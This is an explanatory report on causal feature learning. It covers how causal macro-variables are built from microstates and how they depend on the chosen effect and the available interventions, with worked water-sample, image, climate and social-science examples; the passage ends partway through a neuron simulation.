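# How causal macro-variables depend on the chosen effect and the available interventions

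## What are microstates, macro-variables and interventions?

Causal feature learning (CFL) is a method for finding the coarse variables that matter in a system scientists have measured in great detail. Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt developed it at the California Institute of Technology in the mid-2010s. An overview, *Causal Feature Learning* (2017), describes its aim as discovering high-level causal relations from low-level data. For example, a climate scientist may have satellite readings for thousands of points on the ocean and want to know which patterns in them drive the weather. A neuroscientist may have recordings from a hundred neurons and want to know which features of a picture set off which kinds of activity. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) points out that the usual statistical tools for studying cause and effect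 are of limited help here, because they look for causal relations among a given list of well-defined variables, whereas CFL constructs that list.

A causal macro-variable groups together detailed states, or microstates, that have the same effect on an outcome the researcher chose beforehand. Each group becomes one value of the macro-variable. A researcher who chooses a different outcome, or who can intervene on the system in different ways, may therefore end up with different groups. This dependence matters for whether one level of description is the right one, and for what people refer to with words such as "poison" and "health".

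### Microstates, partitions and macro-variables

A microstate is one complete configuration of a system at the finest level anyone has measured. For a digital photograph, it is the value of every pixel. Pixels count as "micro" because they are the smallest units in the data, even though the physical world contains smaller things.

A macro-variable is a coarse variable whose values each stand for a set of microstates. The CFL software's documentation page *What is Causal Feature Learning?* uses the air in a room as an example. People read the temperature instead of tracking the kinetic energy of every particle, and for many purposes all particle configurations with the same temperature are interchangeable. But two rooms can have the same average temperature while only one has a layer of hot air under the ceiling, which matters when deciding where to mount a thermostat. The documentation adds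 that the features worth preserving depend on the task.

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a laboratory tests samples of drinking water for germs (g), lead (l) and cloudiness (c), recording only yes (1) or no (0) for each. These three features allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 microstates. For instance, (g, l, c) = (1, 0, 1) is a cloudy sample with germs but no lead. Water samples also differ in other ways, but these microstates include only what the laboratory records.

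A partition divides the microstates into groups, called cells, so that every microstate belongs to exactly one cell. Sorting the samples into cloudy and clear gives a partition with two cells of four microstates each. Every macro-variable corresponds to a partition whose cells are its values. A partition can also come from a rule about which microstates count as the same, provided that the rule is consistent (if a is the same as b, and b the same as c, then a must be the same as c). CFL uses the rule "has the same effect as".

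One partition is finer than another, and the other is coarser, if it only subdivides the other's cells. Sorting the samples by both cloudiness and germs yields four cells of two microstates each, which is finer than sorting by cloudiness alone. Many pairs of partitions are neither finer nor coarser than each other. For example, sorting by germs and sorting by cloudiness each split the other's cells.

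The product of several partitions is the coarsest partition that is at least as fine as each of them. Two microstates share a cell of the product only if they share a cell in every partition. The product of the cloudiness and germs partitions is the four-cell partition just described. Adding the lead partition puts each of the eight microstates in its own cell.

Eight microstates can be partitioned in 4,140 ways, and the microstates of a photograph in more ways than anyone could list. CFL selects one partition by comparing microstates with respect to an effect variable, also called the target, which is the outcome the researcher chooses in advance.

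### Seeing and doing: the barometer

"Having the same effect" is a stronger condition than "going along with the same outcome", as the standard example of a barometer shows. A drop in atmospheric pressure lowers the barometer's reading and is often followed shortly by a storm. People can therefore use the reading to predict storms fairly well, but they can't start or prevent a storm by moving the needle or holding it in place.

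Pressure is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and effect and so makes them correlated. Confounders are common in data collected without experimental control. Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim (2021), in *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary*, cite a study that found a correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. They suggest that the developed Western countries where people eat more chocolate also tend to have better education systems.

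The notation for the distinction comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happened to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability that Y would have if something from outside set X to x in every case. Some made-up numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose that pressure is low on 30 per cent of days, that a storm follows with probability 0.70 when pressure is low and 0.10 when it is not, and that the barometer is always accurate. Then:

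- P(storm | reading = low) = 0.70, because a low reading occurs only on low-pressure days.
- P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.28, which is simply how often storms occur.

Zhang and colleagues also use the barometer example, with rain in place of the storm. They mistakenly give the probability of rain after someone sets the needle to low as zero. It should equal the ordinary chance of rain, because moving the needle neither causes nor prevents rain.

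Both probabilities average over the possible values h of the confounder, and they differ only in the weights:

P(Y | X = x) = Σₕ P(Y | x, h) · P(h | x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₕ P(Y | x, h) · P(h)

An observed low reading is evidence about the pressure, so the first formula weights each pressure by its probability given the reading, P(h | x). A forced reading is not evidence about the pressure, so the second formula uses the ordinary weights P(h). *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) makes the same point with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but not if they have just turned it on themselves.

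The do( ) stands for an intervention, which is narrower than an action in general. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), to intervene on a variable is to set its value by a process that overrides its usual causes without changing the processes that govern the other variables. In the entry's example, the flame in a gas grill normally depends on the gas and the igniter, but a cook could instead pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. The flame would then have a new cause, but how the meat cooks would still depend on the flame, and the gas knob would stay where it was.

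Plenty of deliberate actions fail this test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. Imagine an experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure and then sets the barometer dial to match. The dial goes on predicting storms, although a human hand now sets it, because the hand follows the pressure. Or imagine a doctor who hands out a useless drug, and patients who recover because they expect to. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock therefore require four things of an intervention on X that is supposed to reveal its effect on Y:

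1. The intervention alone determines X.
2. It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. It does not itself result from something that affects Y by such a route.
4. It leaves the other causes of Y as they were.

The useless drug fails the second condition, and the weather-watching experimenter fails the third. A randomised trial comes close to meeting all four, because a coin flip, rather than the patients' education or insurance, decides who takes the drug.

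A natural process can satisfy the four conditions, none of which refers to people. We can write do(X = x) for any X, but a given person, firm or instrument can bring about only some of these changes, and agents differ in which ones. The intervention repertoire of an agent or a body of data is the set of interventions that the agent can perform or that appear in the data.

Whether something is a cause also depends on the effect. A barometer has no influence on the weather, but *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) notes that seeing a particular reading may well cause someone to pack an umbrella. An experimenter who forced the needle down every morning would not change the rainfall, but might cause more people to pack umbrellas.

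### Microstates constitute a macro-variable

In their paper on images, Chalupka and colleagues write that pixels constitute the features of an image, just as atoms constitute a table. They argue that one thing can cause another only if the two can be changed separately, at least to some extent. Nobody can change whether a picture contains a horizontal bar without changing pixels, because having the bar just means that certain pixels are dark. On this view, pixels do not cause the face in a picture, and particles do not cause the temperature of a room.

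The water sample works the same way. Take a macro-variable that counts contaminants, with germs and lead each counting as one, so its possible values are 0, 1 and 2. Adding lead to a clean sample raises the count from 0 to 1. The higher count just is the presence of the lead, not a separate event that the lead causes. The lead might later cause a child who drinks the water to fall behind at school, but that harm is a separate event, and someone could still prevent it by pouring the sample down the sink.

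Philosophers commonly build this separation into the idea of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), the standard assumption is that a cause and its effect are not related logically or as part and whole. In biology or neuroscience, it can be hard to tell whether a mechanism causes a phenomenon or constitutes it. *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* argues that researchers may infer constitution only after a long series of experiments has failed to break the link between the two levels, and that even then the inference rests partly on explanatory convenience. The macro-variables discussed here avoid this difficulty because each is by definition a function of the microstates.

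A microstate determines the value of every macro-variable, but the value of a macro-variable usually doesn't determine the microstate. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* gives an example with simulated neurons. The exact firing times determine whether the population produces a joint pulse, but many patterns of firing can produce a 30-hertz rhythm. Chalupka and colleagues therefore define an intervention on a macro-variable as a manipulation that puts the system into some microstate with the desired value. In the water example, four microstates have a contaminant count of exactly 1. A technician who wants to produce "one contaminant" has to choose between germs and lead, and the choice may matter a good deal to a person who drinks the water.

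### Three effects of a water sample

What the water does depends on its microstate. The example has three effect variables, each with invented probabilities:

| Effect variable | Relevant feature | Probability if present | Probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach illness within a week | Germs (g) | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Later learning difficulty | Lead (l) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Clogged filter at the treatment plant | Cloudiness (c) | 0.50 | 0.05 |

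These are probabilities under intervention. If someone put germs into a sample, a person who drank it would have a 0.40 probability of falling ill within a week, whatever the sample's lead content and cloudiness. The numbers are fictional, but exposure to lead paint in childhood can in fact cause learning disabilities.

Samples that are only observed could make cloudiness look dangerous. Suppose that heavy rain washes both soil and sewage into the reservoir, so that half of the cloudy samples contain germs but only a tenth of the clear ones do, and that half of all samples are cloudy. People who drink cloudy water then fall ill with probability 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21, and people who drink clear water with probability 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.058. If the plant took the silt out of every sample but left the germs in, the overall rate of illness would stay at 0.134. Cloudiness predicts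 illness without causing it, as a barometer reading predicts a storm. Rain is the common cause here, as atmospheric pressure is for the reading and the storm.

The example also needs a value concept, meaning one that people use to state what they want or fear. "Safe to drink" will mean that the water has no germs and no lead. Two of the eight microstates qualify, (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because safe water may be cloudy. People who use the phrase have usually measured nothing and want only to know whether to drink, but it still names a macro-variable like any other, with one cell of two microstates and one of six.

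Different people can also do different things to the water. A household with a kettle can kill the germs but cannot remove the lead. A city can replace its lead pipes, but that does nothing about germs from the reservoir. A family that can only choose between the tap and a neighbour's well may change all three features at once but cannot change them separately.

Do the variables that describe the water change if a researcher studies learning difficulties or clogged filters instead of stomach illness? Do they change if the effect stays the same but the available interventions change, from a kettle to new pipes or to a choice between two taps?

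## How does causal feature learning build variables from data?

Causal feature learning partitions microstates in two ways: by the outcomes that accompany them in observational data, and by the outcomes that follow when an experimenter sets them. Experiments usually cost more than observational data, so much of the method consists of using the first partition to find the second, causal one with few experiments.

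### Two partitions of the same microstates

In their paper on images, Chalupka and colleagues take the effect variable as given. Call it T, with the value 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, and let i and j be two microstates of a system I. Two rules then define the partitions:

- Observational partition: i and j belong together if and only if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j).
- Causal partition: i and j belong together if and only if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).

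Here man( ) means putting the system into one exact microstate, such as by setting every pixel of an image, while leaving the rest of the world as it was. Chalupka and colleagues reserve do( ) for interventions on macro-variables. The formula for interventions from the barometer example gives the probability after a manipulation. They define the cause of T in I as the macro-variable whose values are the cells of the causal partition.

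A change to the water example shows how the two partitions can differ. Suppose the laboratory runs out of germ tests and records only lead and cloudiness, which leaves four microstates. Cloudy water still predicts more stomach illness than clear water, so the observational partition has two cells. But lead doesn't cause stomach illness, and adding or removing silt still makes no difference to it, so the causal partition has one cell, which holds all four microstates.

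Chalupka and colleagues use black-and-white images as their own running example. A horizontal bar is a complete row of black pixels and a vertical bar a complete column. Two hidden coin flips decide which bars an image contains. One coin adds a horizontal bar and does nothing else. The other adds a vertical bar and also makes the behaviour T more likely by a route that bypasses the image. T might be whether a particular neuron fires after an animal sees the image. Their probabilities work out as follows:

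| Image contains | P(T = 1) when seen | P(T = 1) when set |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vertical bar only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal bar only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both bars | 1 | 5/6 |

As with the barometer reading, a vertical bar is evidence about the hidden cause only when someone observes it rather than sets it. The "set" column therefore averages over both coin outcomes, which gives (2/3 + 1)/2 = 5/6 with a horizontal bar and (0 + 1/3)/2 = 1/6 without one. The observational partition has four cells, but the causal partition has only two, because the horizontal bar causes the behaviour and the vertical bar merely correlates with it.

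Chalupka and colleagues call the variable that distinguishes the observational cells within each causal cell the spurious correlate. Here, it is the presence of a vertical bar. They prove that the cause and the spurious correlate together predict T as well as the whole image does, and that no other variable that does so has lower Shannon entropy (roughly, the average number of bits needed to record a value).

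Finding the right cells does not determine their effects. Suppose an image can only be all black or all white, and a hidden variable influences both the shade and T. The observational and causal partitions will normally have the same two cells, so the spurious correlate will have nothing to distinguish. The probability of T after seeing a black image will still differ from its probability after someone paints the image black.

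### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the water and bar examples, every cell of the causal partition is a union of observational cells. The Causal Coarsening Theorem shows that this is the normal case. The observational partition may separate microstates that have the same effect, but it almost never groups microstates that have different effects. Chalupka's doctoral thesis, *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (2017), gives the corrected form of the theorem, which holds two partitions fixed. One is the causal partition. The other is the confounding partition, which groups microstates i and j if P(i | h) = P(j | h) for every value h of the hidden variable. Among all the probability distributions over T, the hidden variable and the microstates that have these two partitions, those in which the causal partition is not a coarsening of the observational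 one (counting an identical partition as a coarsening) form a set of measure zero. A distribution drawn at random would fall in that set with probability zero.

The proof turns a failure of the theorem into an equation. Three families of numbers describe any such system:

- α(h, i) = P(T = 1 | h, i), the chance of the outcome given the hidden value and the microstate
- β(i, h) = P(i | h), the chance of the microstate given the hidden value
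- γ(h) = P(h), the chance of the hidden value

The theorem fails only if two microstates i and j have different effects but the same observed probability of T. That observed probability is

P(T = 1 | i) = Σₕ α(h, i) β(i, h) γ(h) / Σₕ β(i, h) γ(h).

With α and β fixed, only γ varies. Setting the expression for i equal to the one for j and multiplying out the denominators gives a polynomial equation in the γ's. A polynomial is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, so finding one choice of γ for which the equation fails is enough to show that it fails for almost every γ.

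Because microstates i and j have different effects, α(h, i) and α(h, j) must differ for some hidden value h. If that value has nearly all the probability, the hidden variable is almost constant and can hardly confound anything. The observed probabilities are then close to α(h, i) and α(h, j), so they differ too, assuming both microstates can occur under that h. For each such pair of microstates, the cases where the observed probabilities agree have measure zero, and since there are finitely many pairs, all these cases together also have measure zero. Chalupka completes the proof by integrating over all values of α and β.

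In the bar-image example, a coincidence would occur if the horizontal bar and the hidden coin each raised the probability of T by exactly 1/2. T would then occur half the time with images that have only a vertical bar and half the time with images that have only a horizontal bar, so both kinds would fall into one observational cell. Their effects on T, however, would be 1/4 and 3/4, respectively. A researcher who tested a single image and applied the result to the whole cell would be wrong about half the images in it.

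With the probabilities Chalupka and colleagues give, the vertical bar's correlation with T is 1/3 and the horizontal bar's is 2/3, although they describe the two bars as correlating equally strongly with the behaviour. If the correlations were exactly equal, the coincidence just described would occur and the theorem would fail on their leading example.

Near-coincidences have positive measure, and researchers with finite data cannot always distinguish them from exact ones. If the two increases were 0.50 and 0.49, they would need tens of thousands of images of each kind to tell the two groups apart reliably.

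The paper on images contains an earlier, false version of the theorem. It held the observational partition fixed and claimed that almost every distribution with that partition had a coarser causal one. But two microstates that share an observed probability by accident will usually have different effects, and fixing the partition did not exclude these accidents. Chalupka credits the philosopher Jiji Zhang with finding an error in the earlier version. Chalupka states openly that the repaired theorem assumes nature contains causal macro-variables. Under that assumption, thousands of images share one observed probability because they share an effect and a relation to the hidden causes. Users of CFL therefore assume that these probabilities do not match by accident, so the theorem cannot show that a given system has macro-variables.

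Causal feature learning reduces the number of experiments needed. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible microstates, about 10³⁰, which is too many to test. In the bar example, the observational partition groups them into four cells. Since every image in a cell has the same effect, the researcher needs to test only one representative from each cell, showing it often enough to estimate the probability of T. The researcher then merges the cells whose representatives had the same effect.

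### Learning the cause of a known effect

The learning algorithm in the paper on images follows directly from this. It takes a set of images with the observed probability of T for each and chooses one image from each observational cell. The researcher measures that image's effect by experiment, and the algorithm assigns the result to every other image in the cell. A neural network then trains on the labelled images to predict the effects of new images.

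Chalupka and colleagues also define a manipulator function, which takes an image and a desired effect and returns the most similar image that has that effect. For an image with a horizontal bar, whitening one pixel of the bar is the smallest change that removes the effect. A manipulator that reliably changes T is good evidence that the network has found the cause, because a network that had learned to detect vertical bars instead would alter the wrong pixels.

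The bar-image experiment tested this on simulated data. Each image contained at most one horizontal and one vertical bar, plus random noise in about 3 per cent of the pixels. The researchers trained a small network on the labelled images and used it to generate altered versions predicted to change the behaviour. They got the true effect of each altered image from the simulation, added these results to the training data, and retrained the network. In the first round, almost 40 per cent of the manipulations failed to change the cause. After twenty rounds, about 6 per cent failed, and the manipulations added or removed horizontal bars while leaving vertical ones alone.

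Because of the first-round failures, the method saves fewer experiments than one test per observational cell would suggest. Those tests gave the network correct labels for the images it had seen, but the altered images were of a kind that did not occur in the original data, and the network's boundary between the two effects was wrong for them. Moving the boundary took another batch of tests in every round. Chalupka and colleagues compare the procedure to training a classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool it.

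A second experiment replaced the simulation with people. The images were handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, and the behaviour was whether a person sees a given digit, such as a 7. In each round, ten networks, one per digit, each altered 1,000 images, changing some to look like its digit and others to stop looking like it. Two hundred paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the 10,000 results. Five workers judged each image, and the majority decided its label. Errors again fell from round to round. The changes were larger than in the simulation, because turning a 9 into a 0 means redrawing whole strokes, whereas removing a bar takes only a few pixels.

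### When the effect also has to be found

In the bar example the researchers knew in advance that they cared about T. Often a scientist has detailed measurements on both sides, as the neuroscientist with pictures and recordings does, and cannot say in advance which patterns in the effect matter. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka and colleagues extend the definitions to this case. Let I be the detailed cause and J the detailed effect:

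- Two cause states i₁ and i₂ belong together if and only if P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)) for every effect state j.
- Two effect states j₁ and j₂ belong together if and only if P(j₁ | man(i)) = P(j₂ | man(i)) for every cause state i.

The two macro-variables are called the fundamental cause and the fundamental effect. Two cause states are equivalent if setting either one leads to the same probabilities over J, and two effect states are equivalent if every manipulation makes them equally likely. Replacing I and P(j | man(i)) with their observed counterparts gives the corresponding observational partitions, and Chalupka's thesis extends the corrected theorem to both cause and effect. The fundamental pair is the coarsest description from which a researcher can recover every P(j | man(i)). Coarser pairs, called subsidiary variables, keep only part of that information.

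In the water example, suppose a clinic records the day of the week each drinker falls ill, or that the drinker stays well, giving eight effect states. If illness is equally likely to begin on any day, each day has a probability of 0.40/7, or about 0.057, after water with germs and 0.02/7, or about 0.003, after water without them. Because the seven days are equally probable for any given water sample, the method groups them into one cell, without illness being specified in advance as the effect of interest. The fundamental effect therefore has two values, ill and well, and the fundamental cause has two, germs and no germs.

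Chalupka's thesis explains the five-step learning procedure with an invented study of colour and skin conductance, a measure of how much people sweat. In the study, red surroundings raise conductance. People near the equator have higher conductance and also see more warm colours, so latitude confounds the relationship between colour and conductance.

1. Estimate the probabilities. From 1,000 simulated observations, a neural network estimates how likely each conductance reading is for each hue.
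2. Cluster. Each hue now has a list of probabilities, one for every reading, and hues with similar lists go together. Each reading likewise has a list, one probability for every hue. When Chalupka specified four groups of hues and two groups of readings, a standard clustering algorithm placed the boundaries accurately. The chance of above-average conductance in the four hue groups was 1, 1/3, 0 and 4/5.
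3. Merge duplicates. A scientist rarely knows the number of groups, so Chalupka also ran the procedure with six clusters on each side and then joined those with nearly equal probabilities. This recovered four hue groups, with some errors at the boundaries, and two large groups of readings plus a small false one.
4. Experiment and merge again. Chalupka picked one hue from each of the four groups and simulated 25 trials with each. Conductance was above average in 22, 1, 6 and 23 of them. Joining the high pair and the low pair left two cells, red and not red. Warmth, which had predicted conductance in the observations, dropped out. A researcher who starts with experimental data can skip this step.
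5. Train a classifier. The labelled examples cover only the microstates in the data. A classifier trained on them assigns a cell to any new microstate.

Chalupka and colleagues applied the same approach to simulated neurons and recovered the causes and effects they had built in. The algorithm clusters microstates by their estimated consequences, so two pictures that look nothing alike can end up in the same cluster. A striking pattern with no causal role should not affect the clusters.

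The procedure is less exact than the definitions. In the fourth step, the analyst sets a tolerance and merges everything within it, so 1 trial in 25 and 6 trials in 25 counted as the same effect. The step that merges effect states also compares proportions, to allow for clusters of different sizes. If illness began twice as often on Mondays as on Tuesdays after every kind of water, the definition would put the two days in separate cells, but the merging step would join them.

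### What the method assumes

The method assumes that macro-variables have a limited number of distinct states. If the chance of illness rose smoothly with the concentration of a toxin, every concentration would have its own effect and the causal partition would not group any of them together. Chalupka and colleagues accept that a system's fundamental variables may be barely coarser than its microstates, and treat whether useful macro-variables exist as an empirical question.

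The estimates also depend on smoothness. In a large image dataset, most images occur only once, and a single outcome gives very little information about a probability. The neural network therefore also uses the outcomes of similar images, which works only if similar microstates mostly have similar effects. This makes it hard to learn a causal difference that depends on one pixel, such as the break in a bar.

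Both kinds of causal partition also depend on the assumption that someone could set any microstate without disturbing anything else. This is nearly true for pictures on a screen, false for people's ages, and infeasible in practice for the weather over an ocean. Researchers studying ages or ocean weather therefore have to stop at the observational partition or find another argument for a causal interpretation.

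### Wind and sea temperature over the Pacific

The climate study applied the method to data that did not come from experiments. El Niño is an abnormal warming of the tropical Pacific, which scientists identify when the sea surface in a specified region is more than 0.5°C warmer than usual. La Niña is the corresponding cooling. Chalupka, Perona, Eberhardt and the climate scientist Tobias Bischoff gave the algorithm maps of east-west wind strength over the equatorial Pacific as the cause and maps of sea-surface temperature over the same region as the effect. They did not specify which regions or temperatures define El Niño.

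The algorithm found a group of westerly winds and a group of easterly winds among the wind patterns. Among the temperature maps, it found a group that looked like El Niño and another that looked like La Niña. Its table of probabilities linked westerly winds to El Niño and easterly winds to La Niña. Both links agree with current climate science if one reads them causally.

That condition matters because nobody can set the winds over the Pacific, so the experimental step was missing. The groups are cells of observational partitions, and a common cause of wind and temperature could also have produced them. The ocean also affects the winds, but the method models causation in one direction only, and Chalupka lists systems with feedback among the open problems. He presents the result as a causal hypothesis that the algorithm formed from raw data. Climate scientists had already reached the same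 hypothesis by other means, so the result is a good check on whether the groups are sensible but a weak test of whether the method can discover something new.

### Job training and newspaper subscriptions

Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, apply the method to data about people. Outcomes such as income are continuous, so they divide them into intervals and compare microstates by the probability of landing in each interval. The corrected coarsening theorem still holds. However, the researcher chooses the intervals, and two microstates whose effects differ only inside an interval will count as the same. They also address the worry that every person's characteristics may have a slightly different effect. Using a result from graph theory, they argue that there are partitions whose cells are uniform on average, although some members may differ from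 the rest. Their applications do not use this result.

Huang and colleagues describe a two-stage version of the algorithm, with reference to the cfl software package. A neural network estimates the probability of each outcome, and then a clustering routine groups the microstates. Among common routines, K-means requires the user to set the number of clusters, while DBSCAN determines it from other settings. Huang and colleagues chose K-means because it made the results easier to display, although they note that the algorithm is meant to find the number of clusters without such guidance.

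The first dataset comes from the National Supported Work programme, a randomised trial of job training that economists have used since the 1980s to test methods of causal inference. Each microstate combined a person's age, years of education and whether they received the training, and the outcome was the change in their income. When the data were split into two clusters, one contained mainly younger people who had received the training and the other mainly older people who had not. With three and four clusters, education also helped distinguish the groups, while one group of mostly untreated people remained stable.

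Many participants under about 20 who had received no training shared a cell with those who had, which suggests that training did little for their earnings. Older participants split more evenly between treated and untreated cells, which suggests that training made more difference for them. Huang and colleagues then ran a conventional regression that let the effect of training differ above and below the average age, and found a large and statistically significant difference in the same direction.

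The regression used the same participants as the clustering, so it confirms that the pattern is in the data but does not test it on new people. Only the training was randomly assigned, not age or schooling, so a boundary between younger and older people is predictive, and the clusters do not show what would happen if someone's age or education changed. Huang and colleagues stress that without random assignment of the training, differences in who received it could produce the same clusters even if it worked equally well for everyone.

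Their second dataset came from a field experiment with 3,347 people. Some received a free subscription to the Washington Post, some received one to the more conservative Washington Times, and some received neither. The outcome was an index of political views, with higher values for more conservative views. Here the microstates were only the background characteristics: gender, age, voting history, party preference, magazine reading and how the researchers had recruited the person. Huang and colleagues clustered these and used the clusters instead of the original characteristics to estimate each newspaper's effect.

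The original study found that both newspapers moved readers slightly in the liberal direction, but neither effect was statistically significant. With the clusters, the estimated effect was still liberal for the Post but became conservative for the Times. The new result looks more plausible, but the change of sign for the Times could easily be due to chance, because the new estimates were similar to the old ones in relative size and significance.

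Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that replacing background characteristics with clusters is safe whenever the original characteristics account for all confounding. The proof requires that people in a cluster would fare alike with the treatment and also without it. The clustering rule only makes them alike in the outcomes they actually had, and two groups can have the same outcomes while differing in how many people received the treatment and how much it helped them. Random assignment protects the newspaper study from this problem, but a purely observational study would lack that protection.

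## Does choosing another effect give another variable?

Choosing another effect usually gives another variable, because the causal partition groups microstates by their influence on the chosen effect. In their paper on images, Chalupka and colleagues write the partition as Π_c(T, I), the causal partition of the images I with respect to the behaviour T. They shorten this to Π_c when the context makes T clear, which makes the partition look like a property of the images alone. The grouping of effect states also depends on which cause a researcher considers. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) therefore includes the cause C in its symbol for the coarse version of an effect E, E*[C].

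Chalupka calls macro-variables task-specific and rejects the idea that the world has one true set of variables. Human vision sorts images partly by the faces in them, but an insect may need to know far more about brightness, edges and motion. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) gives an older, related result about prediction. It groups inputs by the probabilities they give to a chosen output Y. No other partition that keeps all the information about Y is more compressed, but this is guaranteed only for Y.

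The choice of effect does not make the partition arbitrary. If two laboratories both choose stomach illness as the effect, the partition then depends on the water, so both should find that germs matter.

### Three partitions of the same water

Three of the eight kinds of water sample are enough to show that the three effects in the water example give three different variables:

| Sample | Stomach illness | Learning difficulty | Clogged filter |
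|---|---|---|---|
| Germs only | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lead only | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Cloudy only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Choosing illness as the effect groups the eight microstates by germs, learning difficulty groups them by lead, and clogging groups them by cloudiness. The lead and cloudy samples are therefore in the same group for illness, the germ and cloudy samples for learning difficulty, and the germ and lead samples for clogging. Each effect groups a pair of samples that the other two separate, so none of the three partitions is finer than another.

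The sizes of the effects do not matter here. If a milder germ caused illness in only 10 per cent of drinkers, the illness partition would have the same two cells.

A variable built for one effect can be useless for another. A doctor who knows only that a sample contains germs can predict stomach illness as well as the microstate allows, but cannot tell whether the risk of a learning difficulty is 0.05 or 0.20.

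### When one effect is a function of another

Some pairs of effects do have comparable partitions. If U is a function of T, the causal partition for U is either the same as the one for T or coarser.

The proof takes two lines. The probability of any value u is the sum of the probabilities of the values of T that produce it:

P(U = u | man(i)) = Σ P(T = t | man(i)), summed over every t with f(t) = u.

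If microstates i and j give every value of T the same probability, their sums have the same terms, so they also give every value of U the same probability. Microstates that share a cell for T therefore also share a cell for U.

Suppose a clinic records whether each drinker stays well, falls mildly ill or falls severely ill. Suppose also that silt makes infections worse without making them more common:

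| Water | Well | Mildly ill | Severely ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No germs | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Germs, clear | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Germs, cloudy | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The full record gives a partition with three cells. If the clinic records only "ill" or "well", both kinds of water with germs have a 0.40 chance of illness, so the partition has two cells. If it records only whether the illness was severe, the probabilities of severe illness are 0, 0.10 and 0.30, so all three cells remain. A coarser effect may therefore require an equally detailed cause variable.

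The income bands that Huang and colleagues used are also a function of the original outcome, so using them can never split a group that the original outcome keeps together.

The lemma extends to some effects further down a causal chain. Suppose a drinker's chance of missing work depends only on whether they are ill. Two samples that give the same chance of illness then give the same chance of absence. This fails if something else influences both illness and absence. For example, suppose two germs each infect half the population, one only children and the other only adults. Both give the same chance of illness, but only the second keeps people away from work.

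### When two effects share a variable

Two different effects have the same causal partition if they meet two conditions:

1. Both depend on the microstate only through one intermediate quantity m, which the microstate fixes.
2. Each effect has different probabilities for every value of m.

The first condition implies that microstates with the same value of m have the same effect on each outcome, and the second implies that microstates with different values of m have different effects on each. Both outcomes therefore give the same partition, which groups microstates by their value of m. For example, a test strip that turns blue with probability 0.95 when water contains germs and 0.01 when it does not gives the same partition as stomach illness.

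Without the second condition, one partition may be coarser than the other. Suppose the laboratory distinguishes water with no germs, few germs and many germs, and the chance of illness is 0.02, 0.15 and 0.40. If the strip turns blue equally often for few and many germs, the partition for illness has three cells, while the partition for the strip has two because few and many germs share a cell.

Chalupka makes a similar exception for his climate study. He writes that replacing sea temperature with average US income would change the wind variable, unless the winds affected income entirely through the same wind patterns. But this exception covers only the first condition. His algorithm found four wind patterns, and El Niño followed them with the following probabilities:

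- Easterly winds at the equator: 0
- Westerly winds at the equator: 1/4
- Easterly winds north of the equator: 0
- Easterly winds south of the equator: 0

Suppose these probabilities are causal and income responds to El Niño but to no other ocean state. The wind variable for income would then have only two values, westerly at the equator and everything else. If income instead responded equally to La Niña and to cold water off the American coast, all four wind patterns would remain distinct, because they produce one or the other with probabilities of 1, 0, about 0.35 and 0.75.

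The microstate must also determine the intermediate quantity. Suppose water affects two illnesses only through how many germs survive in the stomach, which may be none, some or many. At these three levels, the chance of the first illness is 0, 0.5 and 1, and the chance of the second is 0, 0.2 and 1. One water sample always leaves some germs, and another leaves none half the time and many the other half. Both samples give a 0.5 chance of the first illness, but their chances of the second are 0.2 and 0.5. The samples are therefore equivalent for the first illness but not for the second, even though each illness has a different chance at every germ level.

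### Pulses, rhythms and bars

A simulation by Chalupka and colleagues shows how the cause identified in one system depends on the effect chosen. They modelled 100 neurons with equations designed to reproduce the behaviour of human cortical cells. The input was a picture containing a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, plus random noise. In half of the neurons, a horizontal bar triggered a single joint pulse and a vertical bar triggered a 30-hertz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The paper swaps these pairings in one sentence, but its diagrams and worked examples match the description here. The other half of the neurons did not respond to the pictures and fell into their own rhythm half of the time.

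The researchers generated 10,000 images, 2,500 of each kind, and one recording for each image. They shuffled the order of the neurons, so that the algorithm could not tell which belonged to which half. Because the two responses occur independently, the probabilities are as follows:

| Image | Neither response | Pulse only | Rhythm only | Both responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bars | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
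| Horizontal bar only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Both bars | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The algorithm found four groups of images and four groups of recordings, matching those in the simulation. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that they could assemble such an even mix of images only because they already knew which features mattered.

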